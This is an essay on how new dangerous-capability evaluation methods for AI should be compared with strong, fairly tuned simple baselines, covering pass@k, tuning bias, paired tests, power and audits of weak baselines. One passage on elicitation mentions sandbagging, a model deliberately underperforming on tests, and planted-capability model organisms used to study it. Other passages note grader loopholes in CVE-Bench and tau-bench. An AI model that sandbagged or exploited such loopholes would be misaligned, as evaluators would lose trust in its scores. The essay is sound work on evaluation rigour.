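# Comparing new measurements of dangerous AI capabilities with strong simple reference procedures

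## What is being compared, and with what

Dangerous-capability evaluations test whether an AI model can help someone do serious harm, such as breaking into computer networks or making a biological weapon. AI companies run these tests before they release a model, and they increasingly have outside evaluators run them too. Researchers keep proposing new ways of testing, including agent programs, prompting techniques, automatic graders and trials with human volunteers. They usually support a proposal by comparing its results with those of an older or simpler method. Whether the new method looks better depends a good deal on which method it is compared with and how much effort went into making that method work.

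Suppose a team reports that its new agent solves 60% of a set of hacking tasks, where an older test found 30%. An agent is a model that works in a loop, choosing an action, seeing the result and choosing again. The tasks are capture-the-flag challenges, in which the agent must get into a practice system and find a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent's design may not account for all of the 30-point difference, because many other things may have changed between the two tests.

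The team may have used a newer model. It may have dropped broken tasks, so that the two percentages refer to different sets. It may have installed hacking tools that the older agent lacked. The new agent may also have had several attempts at each task. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent try, it has about a 66% chance of solving it at least once in three tries. (Extra tries add nothing if the model always solves the same 30% of the tasks and never solves the rest.) The new agent may have been allowed to write more, and the grader may have accepted answers that the old one rejected. The team may also have spent much more time adjusting its own agent than the older one.

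These advantages can each be small and still nearly double a score. For example, seven advantages that each multiply the score by 1.1 together multiply it by about 1.95, which raises 30% to 58%. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) gives a similar calculation for disadvantages: if nine features of a test each limit a model to 90% of the performance it could otherwise show, together they limit it to 39%. The paper adds that such features interact in practice and can make up for one another, so these calculations are only illustrations.

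### A score belongs to a model and a procedure

Gringras and Salahshoor say that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration if it leaves out how the testers elicited those capabilities. Of the full texts they audited on reasoning models (models that write out a long chain of thought before they answer), only 21.2% disclosed even whether the testers had switched the reasoning on. Their corpus covers applied fields such as medicine and law, so the figure may not apply to dangerous-capability tests.

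Beth Barnes, who founded METR, a nonprofit that tests models for dangerous autonomous abilities, distinguished benchmarks from evaluations in episode 34 of the podcast AXRP (2024). She said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, while METR thinks of an evaluation as more like a protocol, with one set of tasks for removing the model's spurious failures and another for the actual test. METR's *autonomy evals guide* accordingly packages its tasks with software and guidelines on how to measure accurately.

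Much of the procedure consists of *capability elicitation*, the work evaluators do after training to make a model show what it can do. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists prompts that encourage planning, access to tools such as a command line, choosing the best of several answers, and setups in which several copies of a model criticise each other. It cites research that estimates the improvement from elicitation to be as large as that from five to twenty times more training compute, so elicitation can matter as much as the choice of model.

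Some further terms describe what a procedure contains:

- A *scaffold*, or harness, is the program around a model that lets it use tools and act over many steps.
- A *ReAct agent* is a simple scaffold in which the model alternates between a written thought and an action.
- The *token budget* is the total text, measured in tokens (words or fragments of words), that a model may read and write on one task.
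- *Pass@k* is the share of tasks that a model solves at least once in *k* independent attempts.
- *Oracle feedback* means telling the model during the test whether its submitted answer is correct. An agent that gets it can keep guessing until a guess succeeds.

Researchers compare a new way of measuring a capability with a simple, known one, the *reference procedure*, which many papers call a baseline. The *gain* is the new method's score minus the reference procedure's score on the same model and tasks, so the 30 points in the hacking example are not a gain if the team changed the model. A *matched comparison* is stricter because it also gives both procedures the same attempts, token budget, feedback and tuning effort.

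This differs from the main comparison in most developers' reports, which holds the test fixed and varies the model. For instance, the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) reports that the model CWM scored 78.1% on WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test of biology knowledge with possible weapons uses, while three other open models scored 83.2% to 86.4%. This comparison helps in deciding whether CWM adds to the danger from models already available, but it doesn't show whether a multiple-choice test was a good way to find out.

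### Four claims about a new method

Researchers may claim that a new method elicits more of a model's capabilities, measures them more accurately, measures them with fewer resources, or predicts real harm better. Evidence for one of these claims may not support another.

The hacking team claims to elicit more capability. One can test this by running a good simple agent on the same model and tasks, with the same resources, and measuring how much of the claimed gain remains.

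A higher score is not evidence that a test is more accurate, and sometimes the more accurate test gives the lower score. CVE-Bench is a benchmark of attacks on real web vulnerabilities. For one kind of database attack, its grader searched the database's log for a "SLEEP" command, so an agent could pass by putting that command anywhere in its query, whether or not the database executed it. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) reported this and other faults, and their repairs cut the overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points. A claim of accuracy should be tested with an independent check, such as having experts grade a sample of the answers by hand.

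Claims of cheapness concern short tests that stand in for long ones. *BayesAME* (2026) states the target precisely. If a model's score on question *i* is *s<sub>i</sub>* and the benchmark has *N* questions, the full score is

*R* = (1/*N*) Σ *s<sub>i</sub>*,

and the method has to estimate *R* from a subset of the questions. The plain reference is a random subset of the same size, which *CoT-Core* (2026) includes among its comparisons. How well a random subset does depends on the benchmark. At the same sampling ratio its error in *CoT-Core* was about eight times larger on GPQA, which has a few hundred questions, than on MMLU, which has thousands. A random draw is also not the only simple option. *Efficient Benchmarking Is Just Feature Selection and Multiple Regression* (2026) combined a standard way of choosing informative variables with a standard regression and predicted full scores better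 than specialised methods did. Adding the regression to two of those specialised methods improved them too. In all this work *R* itself counts as the truth, so a short test that reproduces it perfectly also reproduces any faults in the long one.

The hardest claim to support is that a measurement predicts real harm, because such harm is rare and nobody wants to observe it. Tests like WMDP-Bio measure knowledge as a proxy. *The WMDP Benchmark* (2024) gives three replies to the common objection that an attacker's main bottleneck is getting reagents and equipment: laboratory automation and outsourcing may ease that bottleneck, some knowledge helps people get around it (knowing the gaps in DNA-synthesis screening, for example), and knowledge of more dangerous threats raises the expected damage even if the other obstacles remain. These are reasons to measure knowledge, but they do not establish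 how much harm goes with a given score. Establishing that requires watching people attempt something closer to the real task.

### References for each claim

| Reference | Examples | Claim it bears on | What the new method has to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | Guessing; answering without the question; an agent that does nothing | Any claim that rests on a score | Score clearly above it |
| Simple elicitation | Plain prompting; few-shot prompting (a few worked examples in the prompt); repeated attempts; a ReAct agent; ordinary fine-tuning (further training on example tasks) | Elicits more | Score higher in a matched comparison |
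| Ceiling | A true ability that the experimenters already know | Measures more accurately; elicits more | Come closer to the known value |
| Plain short test | A random subset of equal size | Measures more cheaply | Come closer to the full test's score |
| Human reference | People without AI; experts | Predicts real harm better | Track how much the model helps people at a realistic task |

The floor can be surprisingly high. In the section of τ-bench where an agent handles airline bookings, 38% of the tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket. The grader counts such a task as a success if the booking database stays unchanged. An agent that returns empty answers therefore scores 38%, as Zhu and colleagues found, while an agent built on GPT-4o scored 35%.

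Blind guessing gives 25% on a four-option test, but a model may do better by spotting which option looks like an answer. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) dropped every WMDP-Bio question that three other models could get right from the options alone, leaving 868 of 1,273. The baseline for hacking tasks can also be above zero. In *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), an agent told to submit flags without working on the tasks still got nine right.

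Nobody knows the true ability of an ordinary model, so strong elicitation may fall short of it without any sign. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* explains that fine-tuning might fail because a model does a task best by some inhuman strategy that human demonstrations do not teach, or because it needs more examples than the evaluators have. A model may also deliberately underperform on a test, which is called *sandbagging*. To get a known ceiling, experimenters make a *planted-capability model*, often called a model organism, which they train or instruct to hide an ability that they know it has. They can then measure how much of that ability each method recovers. However, an ability that experimenters have hidden may be easier or harder to recover than one that a model conceals on its own or lacks practice in.

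Human references relate a score to what people can do. *Uplift* is how much better people do a task with an AI system than without it. *Best Practice* (2026), a document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, describes the comparison as one with a "status quo" such as an internet search, so the people without the AI system may still have other tools. The network, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, also recommends human scores because without them it is hard to know whether 10% on a test is a strong or a poor result.

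### What makes a simple reference strong

A simple procedure is a fair opponent only if it works as intended, someone has tuned it, and it gets equal resources.

Checking whether it works mostly means reading the transcripts. *model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a forum post with advice for AI companies, recommends reading them to see how common spurious failures are, then fixing those failures. A wrongly formatted command or a missing program can make an agent fail a task that is well within the model's ability. The test itself may also be broken. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to live websites had broken 13 of the 46 browser tasks in OSWorld, a benchmark of computer use, and that this understated one agent's performance on the browser tasks by 28 percentage points. If researchers compare a reference score from before such a repair with a new method's score from after it, the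 effect of the repair will look like a gain from the new method.

Tuning means adjusting a procedure's prompts, tools and settings until it does well. The tasks used for this, the *tuning set*, should be separate from the *evaluation set*, which is used only for the reported score. As a starting point, the International Network suggests using 70–80% of the items for tuning and 20–30% for evaluation, plus a handful to explore with. With 85 hacking tasks, that leaves about 17 to 25 for evaluation, each worth 4 to 6 percentage points of the final score. A team with so few tasks will be tempted to tune on all of them. If it does this for its own agent but runs the reference procedure with default settings, the comparison favours the new agent in two ways, because only that agent was tuned and its tuning included the tasks used for the score.

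Equal resources are hard to define. A single attempt is a poor reference for hacking because, according to *InterCode* (2023), it is mostly impractical for humans or agents to solve such a challenge in one go. Allowing the same number of attempts may not equalize resources either, since a scaffold that drafts five candidate actions at every step can use more tokens in one attempt than a ReAct agent uses in several. Setting the same token budget fixes this but leaves out the engineers' time. Published protocols also differ on whether prompts and settings may vary when the aim is to find the best a model can do. The International Network allows this, but wants grading always to be comparable.

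### Two errors

A weak reference makes the new method's gain look too large, and evaluators may then adopt a complicated method that adds little. If elicitation is weak in both the new method and the reference, even the best score in the study understates the danger. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) defines a false negative as missing a dangerous capability that exists, and a false positive as overestimating one. An inflated gain is a mistake about the method, so it fits neither definition, and the estimate of the model may still be sound.

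A weak reference matters even to an evaluator who only wants to know whether a model is dangerous. A valid score of 60% shows that the model can do at least that much, whatever the reference scored. But evaluators have limited time, and they will spend it on the methods with the largest published gains, which a weak reference can inflate.

How much elicitation is enough depends on the likely attackers, and AISI points out that malicious actors differ widely in skill, expertise and computing resources. Developers do not always account for this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives one company's framework half marks because it lists prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tool use but does not relate them to the efforts of likely attackers.

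Both errors can occur in one study. Suppose the agent with 60% and the older test with 30% in the earlier example used the same model. Someone repairs the older agent's tools, allows it as many attempts and tokens as the new one had, and gets 57%, which shrinks the gain from 30 points to 3. Later another group gives a plain agent a larger budget and gets 85% from the same model. The original study had then overstated the gain from its method by 27 points and understated the model's capability by at least 25. Something similar seems to have happened with InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking tasks. An early test found 29%, a specialised agent reached 72%, and Turtayev and colleagues then got 95% from a ReAct agent with a planning step and five attempts. However, the three teams used different models and slightly different sets of tasks.

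## What statistics says about a fair comparison

The agent that scored 95% on InterCode-CTF had five attempts at each task, and its designers had spent weeks adjusting it. Both advantages raise a score, and luck can also raise it when the set of tasks is small. Probability theory can describe all three effects.

### Repeated attempts

Suppose a model solves a task with probability *p* on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. It fails *k* times in a row with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so for this task

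pass@*k* = 1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>.

Evaluators don't know *p*. They could run *k* attempts and note whether any succeeded, but a single yes or no per task is a noisy measurement. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, instead record a larger number *n* of attempts, count the *c* successes and compute

1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*) / C(*n*, *k*),

where C(*a*, *b*) is the number of ways to choose *b* items from *a*. The fraction is the share of all groups of *k* recorded attempts that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 10 attempts, 56 of the 252 possible groups of five contain only failures, so the estimate of pass@5 is 78%. The estimator is unbiased, meaning that it is right on average. Any given group of *k* independent attempts fails completely with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>, so the expected share of such groups is (1 −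 *p*)<sup>*k*</sup> too.

Putting the observed success rate of 20% into the first formula gives an estimate of 67%. Chen and colleagues show that estimates made this way are consistently too low. The calculation treats the five attempts as drawn with replacement, so the same failure can be drawn twice. The error shrinks as *n* grows, so a team that recorded more attempts would seem to have the better method.

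*Beyond Pass@k* (2026) points out that *pass@k* requires independent attempts from the same distribution. This condition fails if files left from one attempt help the agent in the next. Turtayev and colleagues avoided this by resetting both the agent and its environment between attempts.

A benchmark score is an average over tasks with different probabilities. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) writes it as

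pass@*k* = 1 − E[(1 − *p<sub>i</sub>*)<sup>*k*</sup>],

where *p<sub>i</sub>* is the probability for task *i* and E is the average over tasks. Take a model that solves 20% of tasks on one attempt. If every task has *p* = 0.2, ten attempts raise the score to 1 − 0.8<sup>10</sup>, or 89%. If half the tasks have *p* = 0.4 and half have *p* = 0, the one-attempt score is still 20%, but ten attempts raise it only to 50%. They almost always solve the tasks that the model can do, and they never solve the others.

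Real tasks differ a lot in difficulty, so a one-attempt score cannot be converted into a ten-attempt score from the average alone, and comparing the two is worthless as evidence about methods. The simplest agent that Turtayev and colleagues tried, running GPT-4o, solved 26 of 85 tasks in one attempt and 43 in ten, a rise of 20 percentage points with no change to the agent. If every task had had the same 31% chance of being solved on each attempt, ten attempts would have solved about 83.

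*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) found the same pattern in small language models on 128 mathematics problems. On each problem, the chance that every attempt failed fell exponentially with the number of attempts, *k*. The average across problems fell much more slowly because some problems were very hard. Extra attempts can therefore keep adding small gains for a long time, and no particular *k* is a natural place to stop.

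The choice of *k*, the number of attempts per task, can determine which method scores higher. Suppose method A solves every task with probability 0.2 on each independent attempt, while method B solves half the tasks with probability 0.5 and never solves the rest. B leads by 25% to 20% with one attempt, but A leads by 89% to 50% with ten.

Changing *k* can also change the best settings. One such setting is temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. Chen and colleagues found that one of their models did best at a temperature of 0.2 with a single attempt and 0.8 with a hundred, since more varied attempts are more likely to include a success. A reference procedure tuned for one attempt may therefore be too weak for a fair comparison when both methods get ten.

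Pass@*k* also requires a way to recognise a success. One model that Chen and colleagues trained solved 77.5% of 164 programming problems when tests picked out a working program from 100 candidates, but 44.5% when the researchers had to submit the candidate to which the model assigned the highest probability. A hacker who captures a flag usually knows that the attack worked, but someone with a hundred drafts of a laboratory protocol has no such check.

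### Picking the best of many configurations

A team that tries 20 prompts and reports only the best score tends to overstate how well that prompt works. Suppose it tests each prompt on the same 85 tasks, and every prompt has a true success rate of 50%. The standard error of each score, which is the typical size of its chance error, is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 85), or 5.4 percentage points. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, the largest of the 20 averages 1.87 standard errors. The best score will therefore be about 60% on average, 10 points above the true rate.

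The errors would not be independent, because all 20 configurations run on the same tasks. If the 85 tasks happen to be easy, every configuration scores high, so this shared luck does not add to the excess from choosing the best one. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − ρ).

*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), a guide to the statistics of model evaluations, gives an example in which the success probabilities of tasks range evenly from 0 to 1. A third of the variance in a score then comes from the draw of tasks and two thirds from chance in the answers. If all configurations are equally good on every task, ρ is 1/3 in this example and the excess is about 8 points. The excess disappears if every configuration always solves the same tasks and never solves the others.

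If the team compares its best configuration with a reference procedure that also has a true rate of 50% but was run only once, with default settings, it can expect to measure a gain of 8 to 10 points even though the true difference is zero. Trying 20 configurations of the reference as well, and reporting the best, would make the two errors cancel on average, though both scores would still be too high.

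Scoring the chosen configuration on a separate evaluation set removes the false gain. Luck on the tuning tasks doesn't carry over, so the expected score is 50% again. But if the team sees the evaluation score, changes the prompt and scores again on the same tasks, those tasks have become tuning tasks and the false gain can return. Holding tasks back also makes the score less precise. With 25 evaluation tasks, the standard error of a 50% score is 10 points.

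An evaluation set does not make up for tuning only one method. Suppose one in ten configurations has a true success rate of 60% and the rest have 50%. A configuration picked at random then solves 51% of tasks on average, while the best of 20 solves 59% on average if the tuning set is large enough to identify it. This 8-point lead is real and will persist on any number of fresh tasks. But it is poor evidence for the new method, because the reference procedure might have gained as much from the same search.

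### Reporting the tuning effort

Dodge, Gururangan and colleagues (2019), in *Show Your Work*, recommend replacing the single best score with a curve that shows the expected best score on the tuning tasks after *n* configurations, for every *n* up to the number the researchers tried. If one random configuration has probability *F*(*v*) of scoring *v* or less, the best of *n* random configurations has probability *F*(*v*)<sup>*n*</sup> of doing so. Researchers can estimate *F* from the scores they already have, so the curve needs no extra runs.

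In one of their examples, they tried 50 random configurations each of logistic regression, a simple classifier, and a neural network to judge the sentiment of a text. Logistic regression did better with fewer than 10 configurations, and the neural network did better with more. Reporting only the two best scores would have hidden this. In a random sample of 50 papers from a 2018 language-processing conference, only 10% stated how many configurations the researchers had tried.

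Dodge and colleagues also point out that if a method wins with less tuning than its rival, tuning it more would not overturn the result. If the method with more tuning wins, its lead may come from the method, the tuning or both. A win for a lightly tuned reference procedure over a heavily tuned new agent is therefore strong evidence that the procedure is better, while a win for the agent leaves open which is better.

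The curve assumes that researchers draw configurations independently and at random from a stated range. People who build agents usually read transcripts, fix what went wrong and try again, so each version depends on the last. A log of the versions they tried, with the score of each, would be a rough substitute for the curve. Dodge and colleagues concede that a comparison may be unfair even when each method gets the same number of configurations, because past experience has already narrowed the range for familiar methods. I expect this to help a well-known reference such as a ReAct agent.

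ReAct agents have been public since 2022, and their usual prompts and settings already reflect other people's trial and error.

The selection error described above also affects the curve when the tuning set is small. With 20 equally good configurations and 85 tasks, the curve still climbs from 50% towards 60%. A curve for each procedure can therefore supplement a score on separate evaluation tasks but cannot replace it.

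Two later papers improved the estimate. Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020) proved in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work* that the original estimator is too low on average, because it draws with replacement like the pass@*k* shortcut, and they gave an unbiased one. They also used simulations to test the bootstrap, a common way of getting error bars by resampling the recorded scores. With 50 recorded scores, intervals that should have contained the true value 95% of the time did so only about 70% of the time by *n* = 20.

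Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, derived bands that contain the whole curve with the stated probability. With 48 configurations per model, they found strong evidence that the language model DeBERTaV3 beats its predecessor at every tuning budget. The bands are exact only for continuous scores. Scores out of 85 tasks are discrete, so the bands are still valid but wider than necessary.

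### Comparing task by task

After tuning, the two procedures run on the evaluation tasks, and someone has to decide whether the difference is more than luck. Take two agents that solve 81 and 78 of the same 85 tasks, the counts that Turtayev and colleagues report for their agent with and without its planning step. If one ignores that the tasks are the same, the difference is 3.5 points with a 95% confidence interval from about −4 to +11. (Such an interval contains the true value in 95% of repeated studies.)

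Tasks that both agents solve, or both fail, do not show which agent is better. In the case most favourable to planning, the agents differ on only three tasks, and the agent with planning solves all three. If planning made no difference, each of these tasks would be equally likely to favour either agent, like a coin toss. The probability that three tosses all land on the same side is 2 × (1/2)<sup>3</sup> = 0.25. This calculation is a two-sided sign test, and its result, the *p*-value, is far above the customary limit of 0.05. If the agent with planning had instead solved six tasks that the other failed, and failed three that the other solved, the totals would be the same but the *p*-value would be 0.51.

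The sign test can give a p-value below 0.05 only if two agents get different results on at least six tasks. If they differ on exactly six, the same agent must solve all six. An agent that solves 78 of 85 tasks leaves only seven on which a rival could do better. The rival would have to solve at least 84 tasks to beat it significantly, so these tasks are nearly useless for comparing strong agents.

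For larger sets Miller recommends subtracting one procedure's score from the other's on every question, and computing the standard error from these *n* differences:

SE = √(Var(*s<sub>A,i</sub>* − *s<sub>B,i</sub>*) / *n*).

The more the two procedures succeed and fail on the same questions, the smaller this error is compared with the unpaired one. The formula relies on the central limit theorem, which needs a large sample. In the favourable case for the 81 and 78, the formula gives a *p*-value of about 0.08, while the exact test gives 0.25. Pairing also requires a record of which tasks each procedure solved, which a published total doesn't provide.

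Related tasks add less information than the same number of independent tasks. Several hacking tasks may use the same vulnerable program, and an agent that solves one will probably solve the rest. Miller treats such a group as a cluster and includes the correlations within it in the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the standard error was three times as large with clustering as without it. The 85 hacking tasks include two that are identical, which Turtayev and colleagues kept for consistency with earlier research. Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster, so ten attempts at each of 85 tasks do not give 850 independent results. Miller averages the attempts at each question, then computes the standard error across questions.

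### How small a gain a study can detect

The power of a study is the probability that it detects a gain of a given size. Miller gives the number of questions required as

*n* = (*z*<sub>α/2</sub> + *z*<sub>β</sub>)<sup>2</sup> (ω<sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>A</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K*<sub>A</sub> + σ<sub>B</sub><sup>2</sup>/*K*<sub>B</sub>) / δ<sup>2</sup>.

δ is the gain one wants to detect, and ω<sup>2</sup> measures how much the true difference between the procedures varies from question to question. The σ<sup>2</sup> terms are the chance variation in a single attempt, and *K* is the number of attempts averaged. For a 5% risk of a false alarm and 80% power, the two *z* values are 1.96 and 0.84.

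Miller finds that detecting a gain of 3 points takes 969 questions if ω<sup>2</sup> = 1/9 and there is no chance variation. He describes 1/9 as the value for scores that range evenly from 0 to 1 and have a correlation of 0.5, but his formula gives 1/12, which lowers the requirement to about 730 questions. The following table uses 1/12 and adds the chance variation of 1/6 per attempt that evenly spread probabilities produce.

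| Evaluation tasks | Smallest detectable gain, one attempt per task | Smallest detectable gain, average of ten attempts per task |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 36 points | 19 points |
| 85 | 20 points | 10 points |
| 1,000 | 6 points | 3 points |

Many published gains on hacking tasks would have to be very large to be detected with 25 evaluation tasks. Averaging more attempts lowers the smallest detectable gain, but with 85 tasks it can't fall below about 9 points, even with unlimited attempts.

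Miller advises against lowering the temperature to remove random variation, because this can change the average score. In one of his examples, the average on true/false questions rises from 67% to 75% when the temperature drops to zero. Two procedures run at different temperatures may therefore score differently for that reason alone.

### Modelling tasks, models and scaffolds together

So far, a "true" success rate has meant the rate on an imagined larger population of similar tasks. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) call this *generalized accuracy* in *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, report AI 800-3 of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). They distinguish it from *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the test's fixed set of questions. The distinction matters because a new agent may really be better on these 85 tasks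 without being better at hacking. According to NIST's summary, *New Report*, some pairs of models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy.

Keller and colleagues estimate generalized accuracy with generalized linear mixed models. Such a model typically expresses the log-odds of a correct answer as the sum of a term for the AI model's ability and a term for the question's difficulty, and treats the difficulties as random draws from a common distribution. An evaluator could add a term for the procedure and use that term to estimate the gain. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, the method gave estimates similar to plain averages but with narrower intervals.

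The narrower intervals depend on the additional assumption that the questions' difficulties roughly follow the assumed distribution. Like simpler methods, they also require the questions to resemble a random draw from the population of interest. NIST notes that mixed models offer some ways to check their assumptions, but 25 tasks provide little data for doing so.

Mixed models also separate the variation between questions from the inconsistency on a single question, which helps predict how much repeated attempts will improve results. A set of AI models averaged roughly 83% on each of two groups of questions, one about simple tables and one about logical fallacies. On the fallacies, their results varied less between questions but more between attempts at the same question, so extra attempts should help more there.

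The scaffold can enter the model as well. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs from 22 benchmarks and asked how reliably the results rank the underlying AI models, on a scale from 0 to 1. For *n<sub>i</sub>* tasks and *n<sub>a</sub>* scaffolds, their measure is

σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> / (σ<sub>M</sub><sup>2</sup> + σ<sub>IM</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n<sub>i</sub>* + σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n<sub>a</sub>* + σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup>/(*n<sub>i</sub>n<sub>a</sub>*)).

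The numerator is the variance due to lasting differences between models. In the denominator, σ<sub>IM</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance due to some models suiting some tasks, σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup> is the variance due to some models suiting some scaffolds, and σ<sub>e</sub><sup>2</sup> is the remaining noise. Adding tasks reduces every unwanted term except σ<sub>MA</sub><sup>2</sup>/*n<sub>a</sub>*, which only adding scaffolds can reduce.

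Reliability was 0.94 to 0.99 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.15 to 0.84 for ranking the models themselves. Adding similar tasks, even infinitely many, would have raised the reliability of the model rankings by at most about 0.10. The estimates of scaffold effects are uncertain because each of the nine benchmarks in the main data set had only two or three scaffolds.

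Hardy and colleagues rank models, whereas someone who proposes a new scaffold wants to rank scaffolds. The same argument applies with the roles of models and scaffolds swapped. A team that tests its agent and a ReAct agent on one model learns which agent works better with that model, but it can't learn whether the result holds for the next model by adding more tasks.

### When a gain is not significant

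A non-significant gain does not show that two procedures are equal, because the new method may be considerably better and the study too small to detect it. Under the table's assumptions, a study with 85 tasks and one attempt at each would miss a real gain of 10 points about 70% of the time.

To show that a new method adds little, an evaluator needs to choose an equivalence margin, the largest gain that would be too small to matter, before seeing the results. The evaluator then computes a 90% confidence interval for the gain. If the whole interval lies between minus the margin and plus the margin, the procedures count as equivalent. To show only that the new method adds less than the margin, it is enough for the upper end of the interval to be below the margin.

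In the earlier example, 81 tasks were solved with planning and 78 without it, with planning winning three and losing none. An exact calculation puts the upper end of the interval for planning's advantage at about 9 points. An evaluator with a margin of 10 points could conclude that planning adds little, while one with a margin of 5 points could not. A team that chose its margin after seeing the data could therefore reach either conclusion.

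The margin should be based on the decision that depends on the score. Suppose a company will add safeguards once a model solves 70% of the tasks, and it expects the reference procedure to show the model solving about 50%. A method that adds 5 points would not change the company's decision, so a margin of 5 points is defensible. If the reference result were near 68%, the same gain would trigger the safeguards, so the margin would have to be smaller. The margin should also take cost into account, because a small gain may be worth having if the new method is cheap to run.

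Ruling out small gains takes many tasks. If the true gain is zero, showing with 80% power that the gain is below 5 points takes about 1,000 tasks with one attempt each, or about 290 with ten attempts each, under the table's assumptions.

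## Reruns of published results with simpler methods

Researchers in several fields of machine learning have rerun whole groups of published comparisons with a stronger reference procedure, and two teams have done something similar for hacking tests.

### Audits in other fields

Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach (2019), in *Are We Really Making Much Progress?*, examined recommender systems, which choose the films or products a user sees. McGreivy and Hakim (2024), in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*, examined neural networks that solve the equations of fluid flow, supposedly faster than standard software. Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, tested models that predict how a cell's gene activity changes when researchers turn particular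 genes up or down. Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, rescored language models that had received extra training meant to improve their mathematics.

| Audit | What the auditors reran | Reference | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues | 7 neural methods, the reproducible ones from 18 papers | Tuned nearest-neighbour, graph and linear methods | 6 often lost to the simplest methods; 1 beat those, but not consistently a tuned linear method |
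| McGreivy and Hakim | 10 of 76 articles that claimed to beat a standard solver | Faster standard solvers | 7 lost; 3 kept a smaller lead |
| Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues | 7 deep-learning models | Sums, averages and a linear model | None was consistently better |
| Hochlehnert and colleagues | 9 versions of one small model after reinforcement learning | The same model before that training | 1 improved robustly |

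Averaging these outcomes into one survival rate would be a mistake, because the audits tested somewhat different things. McGreivy and Hakim also report that 60 of the 76 articles (79%) used a weak baseline, meaning that the comparison broke at least one of two rules. The first was to compare at equal accuracy or equal running time, and the second was to compare with an efficient standard method. The 79% is easy to misread as the share of claims that were false.

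In a typical violation of the equal-accuracy rule, a team generated training data with a slow and very accurate solver, trained a network that gave rougher answers quickly, and reported the ratio of the running times. But a standard solver also runs much faster on a coarser grid. When McGreivy and Hakim compared the most cited article in their review with a coarser and more efficient solver, its speed-up fell from a thousandfold to sevenfold. Another article had also reported a thousandfold speed-up, but its network was ten times slower than a good solver. McGreivy and Hakim mostly reran highly cited articles on simple one- and two-dimensional problems, so 7 in 10 isn't an estimate for the other 66 articles either.

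In recommender systems, the problem was mainly how the baselines were tuned. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues tried 35 settings for each of their simple methods, whereas most of the original papers gave too little information to tell how the baselines were tuned. On one dataset, recommending the most popular items to everyone put the right item in the top five for 54% of users, compared with 42% for the neural method.

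The auditors did not retune the neural methods but used the settings that the original authors had published as best for the same datasets. This is reasonable, but it leaves open whether the neural or the simple methods had received more effort. The auditors also found faults that better tuning would not fix. The code for two of the seven methods used the test data to determine when to stop training. Another method beat the best simple method by 50% on the odd training-test split that its authors had shared, but fell behind when the auditors split the data at random, as the paper described. In a larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research*, Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues (2019) found that simple methods could outperform 11 of 12 reproducible neural ones.

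A reference can also be broken. The published comparison for scGPT, one of the gene models, included a linear model, but according to Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues, the linear model seems to have predicted no change for any gene missing from its training data. Their own reference predicts the effect of changing two genes at once by adding the effects of changing each gene alone. All seven deep-learning models made substantially larger errors than this sum on 62 gene pairs that were not in their training data.

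An audit can also be unfair if the auditors run the new method badly. Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues therefore asked the original authors to review their code. One team sent a correction that made its model do worse, so Ahlmann-Eltze and colleagues reported the earlier result. In *Systema*, a separate test on ten datasets, simple averages again performed about as well as the specialised models. But the review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites later benchmarks with other measures of error on which the large models do better, and considers the matter undecided. The claim that no model beat the simple methods may therefore depend on the measure of error.

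The reasoning audit is mostly about how chance affects test scores. Its best-known test, the 2024 AIME mathematics exam, has 30 problems, so each problem counts for 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues found that scores on small exams like this had a standard deviation of 5 to 15 points when they changed only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Moving a model to a different computing cluster could shift its score by up to 8 points. One project had reported gains of 10 to 15 points from reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers. Over ten runs, its three models averaged 28.9%, 31.3% and 29.7%, compared with 28.7% for the original model.

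Hochlehnert and colleagues accept only one model, DeepScaleR, as a robust improvement. It scored 37.0% on the 2024 exam and 30.3% on the 2025 exam, compared with the original model's 22.3% on the 2025 exam. They reject FastCuRL as overfitted to the 2024 exam, although it scored 36.3% on that exam and 27.0% on the 2025 one. This verdict seems weakly supported, because the two models are only one problem apart on the 2025 exam. Two of the other versions were trained to write shorter answers rather than better ones, so counting them as failures is a little unfair.

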